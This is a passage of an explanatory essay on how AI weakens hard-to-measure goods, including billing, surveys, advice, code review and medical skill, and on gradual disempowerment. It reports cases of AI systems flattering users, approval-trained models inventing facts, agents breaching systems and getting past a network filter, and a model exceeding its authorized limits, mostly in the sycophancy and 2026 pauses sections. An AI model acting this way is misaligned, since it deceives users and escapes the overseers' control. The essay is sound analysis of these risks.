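Medical notes raise a similar problem because hospitals use them to decide what to charge. An AI scribe drafts the note from the conversation between doctor and patient. Some American hospital groups have reported recording more diagnoses and billing more per visit after adopting AI scribes, and insurers have objected to the cost. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, pays roughly $90 for a routine visit and $130 for a moderately complex one. If AI notes moved 10,000 visits a year from the lower rate to the higher one, a hospital would earn about $400,000 more.

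Busy doctors leave things out of their notes, so some hospitals that bill more with AI scribes may be charging for work they always did. But a scribe could also list a condition that the patient mentioned and the doctor never treated. The note can't be used to tell which happened, because its accuracy is in dispute. An insurer that uses AI to check the bill against the note can confirm only that the two match. Researchers who use the notes to track disease could also mistake better record-keeping for a sicker population.

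### Statistics with fewer people behind them

Official statistics depend on people answering questions, and fewer people are answering. In October 2023 Britain's statistics office suspended its usual employment estimates because the response rate of its main survey had fallen below 20 percent. In the United States, the response rate for the equivalent survey fell from about 90 percent in the early 2010s to under 70 percent by 2025.

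Statistical offices use AI mainly for routine work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics, for example, uses machine learning to classify most descriptions of workplace injuries, and people can recheck a sample of the results. Using AI to fill in missing survey answers would be riskier. Suppose 20 percent of people respond to a survey, and 4 percent of them are unemployed, compared with 6 percent of those who don't respond. A model that learns from the people who responded will tend to predict 4 percent for the others too, unless it has data on what makes them different. The table would then look complete but show a rate of about 4 percent, when the true rate is 5.6 percent.

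Tax and benefit records can help because they don't depend on who answers a survey. But they miss people who work for cash, who may also be less likely to answer surveys.

### Whether human reports were any better

People have long written self-serving reports. American officers in Vietnam invented enemy deaths, police in England failed to record crimes, and the lead industry paid for Robert Kehoe's research. A report that an AI drafts from a recording of an arrest may be more accurate than one written by an officer who wants to justify the arrest.

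This is a good reply to anyone who treats human reports as the standard, but errors that differ from one author to the next partly cancel out, while a shared error doesn't. Suppose 1,000 people each estimate something with a typical error of 10 points. The typical error of their average is about 0.3 points if their errors are independent, but about 3.2 points if the errors have a correlation of 0.1, and in that case adding more people barely reduces it. People can share errors too, especially when they all want to please the same boss, as in Vietnam. AI would do the most harm where it replaced many authors who had made different mistakes.

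AI can also help detect fabrication. A program could have looked up every work cited in Deloitte's report before publication, at almost no cost. It could also compare thousands of police reports with their recordings and flag those that differ most. Such checks work when the program can consult something outside the document. Software that only detects AI writing is less useful, because knowing whether AI wrote a report doesn't establish whether the report is true.

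### What independent checks cost

In a random audit, auditors pick a few cases by chance and investigate them without relying on the paperwork. For police reports, they would find the people involved and ask them what happened. If 10 percent of reports contained a serious error, auditors would need to investigate about 400 to estimate that share to within 3 percentage points. At $500 each, that would cost $200,000. A large city could afford that every year and also use the results to learn which errors its AI checkers miss. Hossain and colleagues similarly recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that AI judges share. But an audit of 400 reports will probably miss a rare abuse, and auditors can't find a harm that the people they interview haven't noticed.

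Physical sensors measure the world more directly than written reports do. For example, a city can test its sewage for a virus, and the result doesn't depend on how doctors write their notes. But equipment and laboratories cost money, and sensors that track people reduce their privacy. Sensors work best for goods with a physical trace, such as clean air. No instrument can measure whether welfare recipients feel that officials treat them with respect. AI may well interpret the sensor data too.

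Provenance records track where a document came from and who changed it. They can prove who said something, but not that it is true. A camera can attach a digital signature that no longer matches if someone alters the file, and Draft One could save its first draft alongside the officer's edits. This would take fairly little effort, though the police and Axon might not welcome having the two versions compared in court. For surveys, the polling company Verasight (2025) offers a related solution in *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”*. The company checks that its participants are real people, which takes more effort and may put off people who are wary of giving out personal details.

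For goods we can learn about only by asking people, such as trust in the police, the best check may be an old-fashioned survey. Westwood thinks polls that select people by address are probably immune to AI respondents, and an interviewer who visits those addresses can see who is answering. But visits are expensive, and response rates are falling for these surveys too. And if residents have spent years getting their news and advice about the police from AI systems similar to the one that wrote the official report, their honest answers may contain the same errors as the report.

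## What competition rewards

Independent checks cost money, and a company that pays for them may have to compete with companies that don't. If buyers can't tell them apart, the careful company has higher costs but no advantage in sales. Companies then have a reason to concentrate on what buyers can see, even if nobody in the industry wants to neglect the rest.

### What buyers can't judge

A shopper can judge the color of a coat before she buys it, and she learns whether bread is stale when she eats it. But buyers can't judge some qualities even after the purchase. If a mechanic replaces a part and the car runs again, the owner still doesn't know whether the old part was at fault. In 1973 the economists Michael Darby and Edi Karni called these credence qualities, and goods that depend on them are now called credence goods. AI tutoring is largely a credence good, because a student knows whether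 she enjoyed the lessons but not whether she would have understood the material better with another tutor.

The economist George Akerlof had already shown in 1970 that hidden quality can destroy a market. Suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $10,000 to their owners, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at one and a half times that but can't judge its quality before buying. Every car should change hands. But at a price of $6,000, only people whose cars are worth less than $6,000 to them will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $3,000 to their owners and $4,500 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $6,000. At any price p, the average car on offer is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, so nobody trades. Real markets for used cars survive partly because a buyer can hire a mechanic, and because someone who buys a bad car (a "lemon") soon finds out and warns her friends. The buyer of a credence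 good may never find out that it was bad, and so may never warn anyone.

Suppose a company spends c more per customer to protect a hidden quality. If a share s of customers can recognize that quality and would pay w more for it, the extra spending pays for itself roughly when

s × w > c.

If an AI tutoring company spends $2 a month per student on checking what students remember, and could charge $10 more to parents who recognize the difference, at least one parent in five must recognize it for the company to recover the cost. That share may be close to zero for a credence good, whose quality buyers can't easily judge even after using it. The company might do the checks anyway out of conscience, but it would then have less money than its rivals to spend on growth.

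Richard Ngo describes a similar problem in whole societies in *Economic efficiency often undermines sociopolitical autonomy* (March 2026). He defines autonomy roughly as the ability to survive and pursue one's plans even when others turn hostile, and he applies the term to families, communities and nations as well as individuals. He argues that the short-term benefits of efficiency tend to be easy to count, while economic frameworks struggle to capture the longer-term benefits of autonomy. For example, a city that hands its records to the cheapest AI supplier saves money in this year's budget but loses the staff who could manage the records without that supplier. That loss may not matter until the supplier doubles its price.

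Some commenters on the essay replied that economics has absorbed much of this thinking since the 1970s. That is fair, since an economist can treat dependence as a risk and a city can pay to keep a second supplier. But someone has to estimate the chance of a dispute that hasn't happened yet, while the saving from using one supplier is already in the accounts.

### Models trained to win an audience

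El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when developers train language models to win customers, votes and attention. The title refers to blogger Scott Alexander's use of the god Moloch as a symbol of competition that leaves everyone worse off. El and Zou had two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news. Twenty simulated people with different biographies, all played by GPT-4o mini, chose between two versions of each message. El and Zou then trained the models on the versions that the majority preferred.

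The table gives results for a variant in which the models also learned to predict the audience's comments. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. GPT-4o judged whether each message misrepresented its source.

| Message and fault | Model | Gain (points) | Faulty before | Faulty after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales pitches, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.5 | 0.9% | 1.3% |
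| Sales pitches, misrepresentation | Llama | 5.9 | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Campaign statements, disinformation | Qwen | 3.0 | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Campaign statements, disinformation | Llama | 4.9 | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media posts, disinformation | Qwen | 7.5 | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media posts, disinformation | Llama | 2.4 | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Faults became more common in five of the six rows, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed a bombing's death toll from at least 78 to 80. A buyer can feel what the case is made of when it arrives, but few readers will check the death toll.

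The percentages in the abstract make the increases look larger than they do in the table. Qwen's 188.6 percent increase in disinformation on social media amounts to about 3 extra posts in 100, and Llama's 14 percent increase in misrepresentation is about 3 extra pitches in 1,000. The abstract also pairs results from different models. The 4.9 percent gain in votes is Llama's, while the 22.3 percent rise in disinformation is Qwen's, from a training method that gained Qwen only 2.4 points. People checked GPT-4o's judgments on just 20 messages for each kind of fault, too few to rule out an error rate of 1 in 100. That rate would matter a great deal when GPT-4o flags only 2 or 3 messages in 100.

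The results also depend on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by biography, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18 percent on average and populist language in campaign statements by 19 percent. Disinformation in campaign statements didn't rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior on social media fell slightly.

El and Zou tested one result on real people, who preferred the trained Llama's sales pitches in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 percent. That closely matches the simulation, but it confirms only that people found the pitches more appealing. Neither these people nor the simulated customers received the product, asked for a refund or warned a friend. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish fabrications because they can draw on outside knowledge. They also suggest that simulated customers will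 become more realistic if people let AI assistants do their shopping, since real customers will then be language models too.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has trained a product partly on its users' approval. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

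The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In its first account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

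Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard sets of test questions, including most of those about behavior. The company also gave the new version to a small group of users and compared their reactions with other users' (an A/B test), and the group seemed to like it. None of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time and were researching related problems. The safety tests that could block a launch focused mainly on harm by malicious users.

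Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who had spent time talking to the model, reported that its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its change in tone, though none explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the measurements. It launched the model because users in the trial had liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as hoped. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to testers' impressions, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even if the evidence was only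 qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.

OpenAI corrected the problem quickly, and its last promise is a real attempt to protect something it can't measure well. But the failure was unusually visible. The flattery was blatant and arrived all at once, the old version was still available, and by OpenAI's count 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so many could notice. If the same change had been spread over ten small updates, users might not have had a single obvious change to complain about. OpenAI also doesn't blame competition for the launch in its accounts, so the incident is better evidence of how much a popular metric can influence a company than of what rivals force it to do.

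### Advice that people prefer

Milder flattery was common before OpenAI's update and remained after the rollback. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models 2,000 posts about personal conflicts from an online forum. Forum members had judged the writer of each post to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time on average. One of the eleven was a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, five months before the update.

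Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. They had instructed half of the chatbots to treat the person's actions as justified and the other half to treat them as unjustified. People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers 9 percent higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher.

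Reading one reply about an imaginary conflict had similar effects. Believing that the reply came from an AI rather than a person didn't change people's judgments, though they trusted it less. When these participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 percent of those who had read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one.

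The comparison exaggerates the harm of ordinary flattery, because the only alternative was a chatbot that disapproved of whatever the person had done, not a neutral one. In the live conversations, nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people who felt less inclined to apologize may have had nothing to apologize for. The imaginary conflicts are better evidence of bad advice, because forum members had judged those writers to be in the wrong.

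Even a slight preference for flattery could matter in a competitive market. Suppose a flattering chatbot keeps 95 percent of its users each month and a more candid one keeps 93 percent. After a year, the first still has 54 percent of its original users and the second has 42 percent. A developer who compared the two would see the flattering chatbot's large commercial advantage, but not how many apologies its users never made because it flattered them.

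### More code than people can read

Employers can also reward a proxy in place of the result they want, and software companies have kept unusually good records of the effects. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which other engineers usually review before merging. The company paid for as much AI as its engineers wanted to use.

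By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the target. He and colleagues found little sign of gaming, which Goodhart's law gives reason to suspect. Developers weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. The gains began when each developer started using AI, and little changed when the officer announced the target. The study's main estimate, which compares developers with their coworkers in the same month, is that AI raised output by 46 percent, but He and colleagues caution that developers chose when to adopt it.

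Human review suffered. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed dropped from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. There were also about 310 pull requests for every 100 before, so the number without a human reviewer rose from 11 to roughly 99. When people did review a change, they approved it without comment more often than before.

The share of changes that engineers had to undo didn't rise, which suggests that the code was no worse. But review also teaches engineers how their colleagues' code works, and the target didn't measure that. The loss may become apparent only when someone has to repair a system that no employee understands. If AI can explain the system well enough, the loss may never matter.

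The decline in review may also depend on who is using AI. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers at least 54,000 merged pull requests per quarter. People typically reviewed those with traces of AI about 8 percentage points less often than the rest, but weighting the figures by contributor removes the gap. Review comments per thousand lines also fell for all kinds of pull requests, including those with no trace of AI.

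Developers can write much more code without releasing much more software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. AI agents that work alongside a developer raised the number of lines written by 741 percent, pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) by 65 percent and software releases by 20 percent, according to IT Brew. A manager who counted lines would think the team was producing eight times as much. When developers also used agents that work more independently, coding activity rose by up to 180 percent and releases by 30 percent, MIT Sloan reports.

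Demirer and colleagues think human work is the bottleneck. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, far below the 1 of the product column in the three-good example. If the two have equal weight, a simple formula with that elasticity is

output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is AI effort and H is human effort, both starting at 1. Raising A to 2.8 while H stays the same increases output by only 24 percent. Even unlimited AI effort would increase it by no more than 26 percent.

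Developers released somewhat more new apps, but total app use didn't rise. That partly favors the optimist, because users evidently didn't reward companies just for producing more code. Quartz (2026) notes that the study leaves out companies' internal software and that some of the new code may not have reached users yet. It also describes an earlier METR trial in which developers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster. Their employers might have believed them if the trial hadn't timed the work and found that it took 19 percent longer with AI.

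### When trust pays

Companies do protect qualities that buyers can't see, partly because a trusted brand is valuable. If customers pay an extra $10 million a year because they trust a company, and the company discounts future income at 10 percent a year, their trust is worth $100 million. If customers would discover cheating immediately, the company would be foolish to risk that trust for a smaller gain. But if they wouldn't discover it for 20 years, the loss is worth only about $15 million today. Brands therefore protect these qualities best when customers buy often and soon learn what they bought.

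Warranties work when both sides can recognize a failure and agree on its cause. A warranty costs more to offer on a bad product than on a good one, so it is a believable sign of quality. Microsoft, for example, has promised to cover certain copyright claims against business customers who use its AI, and such claims are easy to recognize. It would be much harder to guarantee that a chatbot's advice won't damage a marriage, because the two sides could disagree about what caused the damage.

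Legal liability helps because it raises costs for careless rivals too. El and Zou point out that American law already prohibits deceptive selling, so a company whose AI falsely advertises a silicone case could face penalties. For harms to health or property, though, someone usually has to know about the harm and prove who caused it. Even smokers, who knew which product to blame, won almost nothing from cigarette companies for decades.

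Professional norms can protect a quality that clients can't judge, provided that other members of the profession can judge it. When researchers sent a patient who needed no treatment to 180 Swiss dentists, more than a quarter recommended treatment, but most didn't, although they could probably have got away with it. Norms are weaker when auditors or other checkers are paid by the client they check. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen approved Enron's misleading accounts while earning large consulting fees from the company. Norms can also fail under a heavy workload, as they did in code review at the company that doubled its pull requests.

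Finally, buyers can pay someone else to check. In the 1890s, American insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment, because they had to pay for the fires that faulty equipment caused. This works when the people paying for the test would bear the loss and a laboratory can find the fault. A bank that buys an AI system to detect fraud is in a similar position, since it can test the system on old cases and will lose money if the system fails. A woman who asks a chatbot about a quarrel with her sister has no old cases to test it on, and people in her position rated the flattering chatbot higher.

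## Whether a slow drift could be reversed

People might notice a drift only after it has gone on for years. Suppose a city learns in 2040 that its residents have become much worse at settling quarrels, partly because chatbots have flattered them for fifteen years. The discovery would help only if the city could still do something about it.

Three obstacles could prevent a slow drift from being reversed. What was lost may no longer exist, as when the last speaker of a language dies. People may no longer be able to repair the damage, as when a city has closed its complaints office and everyone who knew how to run one has retired. Or people may not notice the loss because they can't remember anything better. A city can train new investigators and use old records to show residents what they used to have, but nobody can bring back the last speaker. One obstacle can also lead to another, since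 people who have forgotten what the complaints office did have no reason to pay for a new one.

### The price of waiting

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a similar point about fossil fuels, whose effect on the climate became clear only after whole economies depended on them.

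Suppose a repair costs C today and its cost doubles every two years. After t years it costs

C × 2^(t/2).

A five-year delay multiplies the cost by 5.7 and a ten-year delay by 32. If the repair is worth B and would cost C today, it stops being worthwhile after 2 × log₂(B/C) years. A repair worth 100 times its present cost would stop being worthwhile after about 13 years.

Real costs don't have to grow like that. The United States took far longer than 13 years to phase out leaded gasoline, and the phase-out was still well worth doing. People can also undo choices that look permanent. Jedlička uses railway gauges as an example of lock-in, in which past choices become hard to reverse, but in 1886, after months of preparation, railways across the American South moved one rail about three inches inward on more than 11,000 miles of track, mostly within two days. The owners could see what the mismatch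 with northern railways cost them, and they agreed on the solution. A city that wants its residents to be better at apologizing can't see its losses that clearly and has no agreed solution.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. For AI, that could mean keeping a second supplier, or keeping some staff who can do the work without it. AI might also make some repairs cheaper, for example by moving a city's records from one supplier's system to another's.

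### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025) that a slow loss of human influence could become permanent. They think the economy, culture and the state serve people fairly well mainly because each needs people. Voters and shoppers steer these systems on purpose, but the need for human workers, audiences and soldiers also protects people without anyone planning it. AI that could take over all these roles would remove that protection.

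In the United States, about 60 percent of GDP goes to workers, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP. Companies supply coffee because people earn wages and can buy it. If AI did most of the work, people would earn less and have less say over what companies produce, and strikes would lose much of their force. Companies and workers might also stop investing in a skill as soon as they expected AI to replace it, so the skill could be lost before AI was ready to take over.

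Culture depends on people to believe ideas and pass them on, so an ideology that ruins its followers tends to run out of them. If AI systems could write, select and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could survive without healthy human followers. It could also change faster than people learned to resist it.

Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army. Soldiers can refuse an order, and citizens can revolt. A government that got its revenue from taxing AI companies and used AI for its security would have less to fear from either. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to states funded by oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens.

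A loss in one system can also make the others harder to correct. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their profits on lobbying and advertising, as tobacco companies did, and so weaken the laws and attitudes that might have restrained them. Even a sensible fix may move the problem elsewhere. If AI takes most jobs and the government pays everyone an income, people rely on the government for their living at a time when it no longer depends on their taxes.

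This is a serious argument, but governments don't look after people only because they need their labor. Retired people do little paid work but have a great deal of political influence because they vote. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. However, it still relies on human taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so its experience is only weak evidence about a state that needs none of them. Kulveit and colleagues point out that nobody has seen such a society, which makes their argument hard to test.

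They propose indicators that could give some warning.

| System | Proposed indicators |
|---|---|
| Economy | AI's share of GDP, separate from labor and capital; the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes; AI spending that no person supervises |
| Culture | The share of popular content that people mostly create; how common and how deep relationships with AI are |
| State | The complexity of laws; AI's role in courts, policymaking and security; whether elections and other democratic methods still affect outcomes |

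They also want to track AI's role in activities such as lobbying, which turn economic power into political power. They admit that these figures often have no outside standard for comparison, and they leave open how much lost influence would be too much. Several of the indicators would be poor targets. A manager who signs whatever an AI recommends could count as a human decision-maker, and an AI could write short, simple laws that nobody wanted. Whether elections still change what governments do is closer to what matters, but much harder to measure.

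### Doctors who get used to AI

Medicine provides some direct evidence on whether people lose a skill when AI takes over part of it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the colon to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centers introduced AI that highlights possible growths on the screen, and switched it on or off depending on the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

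The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. In colonoscopies done without AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients afterward. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the growths the doctors missed may have been mostly the less dangerous ones.

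The study wasn't randomized, and the patients in the second period were slightly younger. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani points out that the total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired. He also doubts that someone with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and suggests the doctors may have changed their habits instead. Allan Tucker adds that the endoscopy department went through major changes midway through the study.

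In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may be moving their attention to other parts of the examination, and that this is harmful only if nobody maintains the skills needed when AI fails. They recommend regular practice with the AI switched off, and separate audits of how well doctors perform with and without it. In their reply, the Polish researchers described their study as a way to generate hypotheses rather than settle the question.

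A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used AI. The table shows the share of examinations in which they found a polyp at least 5 millimeters across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
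| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results after AI differed significantly from its results before. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. However, some inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study.

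If the Polish effect is real, it could also distort estimates of AI's benefits. Suppose doctors found adenomas in 28 percent of patients before AI, and now find them in 30 percent with AI and 22 percent without it. A trial comparing detection with and without AI today would show a benefit of 8 points, although detection with AI is only 2 points higher than before. The Polish researchers warn that existing trials may exaggerate the benefit this way.

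A doctor who has become a little careless can probably recover in weeks, but a profession may not. Another letter to the journal warns that trainees who learn with AI might never develop the habits of a good unaided observer. If careers last 30 years and hospitals stop teaching people to work without AI, about a third of the doctors who can do it will retire within ten years. After 30 years nobody will be left to teach the skill, though recordings and manuals would help people relearn it.

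### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička thinks accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* portray society as too passive. He argues that they include feedback that makes losses worse but leave out feedback that would slow them, such as protest and political conflict. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Unions in creative industries have gone on strike over AI. He thinks workers who lose their jobs to AI may be better at organizing than earlier groups, because many are highly skilled. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to diverge, so a loss in one place need not become global.

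He calls one possible outcome a "social singularity", in which people's expectation of extremely powerful AI changes society enough to redirect AI before it arrives. A forecast that people will lose control could turn out wrong because people believed it and acted, just as a bank can fail because its customers expect it to.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They wrote that people might notice what was happening and still fail to stop it, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence the same governments and public opinion that any resistance would need. Governments with AI surveillance could also stop protests before they spread. Kulveit and colleagues propose regulation, taxes on AI and stronger democratic institutions, but they expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, since countries that accept fewer limits may grow richer and more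 powerful. They say little about how public resistance would unfold.

Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived and that current protests are too small to halt AI. Governments might suppress a revolt and delay change for decades. He also accepts that society could follow the gradual path for a long time before any unrest broke out.

His examples also mostly involve people who knew what they were losing. A weaver could see the loom that threatened his wages, but residents whose city has become slightly less neighborly have nobody to strike against. Resistance may therefore protect jobs much better than it protects unmeasured goods. Some people would also resist giving AI up, as Jedlička expects of groups that come to depend on it. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, attached users protested, and the company restored it for paying customers within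 days and didn't retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies paused work several times in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run of that kind on hold until August 28, according to its September post "Path to Astra". Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. In an August post, "Improving our alignment and security efforts", it said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

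On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits in internal tests, Reuters reported, citing the Wall Street Journal.

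These decisions are good evidence that companies can pause even when they have strong commercial reasons to continue. But the decisions followed specific failures that staff could find in a log, and most of those failures had an identifiable victim. If advice got worse gradually, a company would have no obvious point at which to stop.

The pauses were also fairly easy by Collingridge's standard, because OpenAI hadn't released GPT-6.1 Astra and no hospital or city depended on it. Withdrawing a system that doctors had relied on for ten years would be much harder, particularly if they had stopped practicing without it. Competition may also limit how long a company will wait. In February 2026, Semafor reported that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

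### Whether a half-corrected world can last

Carl Shulman's comments on *What failure looks like* suggest that a partial drift would not last long. He argued that people will use AI to fix the remaining problems if they still have fairly well-aligned systems, but will go on to lose nearly all control over the future if they can no longer reverse the drift. He allowed for one mixed outcome, in which AI systems could take over some states, such as the United States and China, while a state such as Japan keeps its AI under human control and both kinds of state survive. Earlier in the exchange, Christiano had agreed that an AI takeover would come soon after things went wrong, perhaps in about a year.

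A simple equation can represent this argument along with the disagreement between Kulveit and Jedlička. Let x be the share of its means of correction that a society has lost. Each year, x changes by

x × (a − b(1 − x)).

Here a is the rate at which losses lead to further losses, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, and b is the rate at which a society with all its means of correction would undo losses, as Jedlička hopes. The factor 1 − x is there because a society that has lost some of those means undoes losses more slowly.

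Suppose a is 0.06 and b is 0.10. A society that has lost 20 percent of its means of correction recovers 0.4 points in the next year, while one that has lost 60 percent loses another 1.2 points. Loss and recovery balance at x = 1 − a/b, or 40 percent. A society that has lost less than this eventually recovers, while one that has lost more eventually loses the rest, as Shulman expected. If a is larger than b, there is no such threshold and even a small loss keeps growing.

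But an unstable situation can last a long time. With these invented numbers, a society that has lost 42 percent of its means of correction would lose less than 0.1 percentage points more in the next year and take about 17 years to reach 44 percent. Its people could reasonably think that nothing was changing. GDP has been in use for nine decades with its flaws only partly corrected. Shulman was thinking of a world with powerful AI, which could speed up both the losses and the repairs. If both rates were ten times as high, the threshold would still be 40 percent, but going from 42 to 44 percent would take about two years.

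A society that had lost 42 percent of its means of correction could start to recover with a single reform that restored slightly more than 2 points. At the slower rates, a society that waited 46 years would have lost about 56 percent, and it would need a reform roughly eight times as large with less than half of those means left to carry it out.
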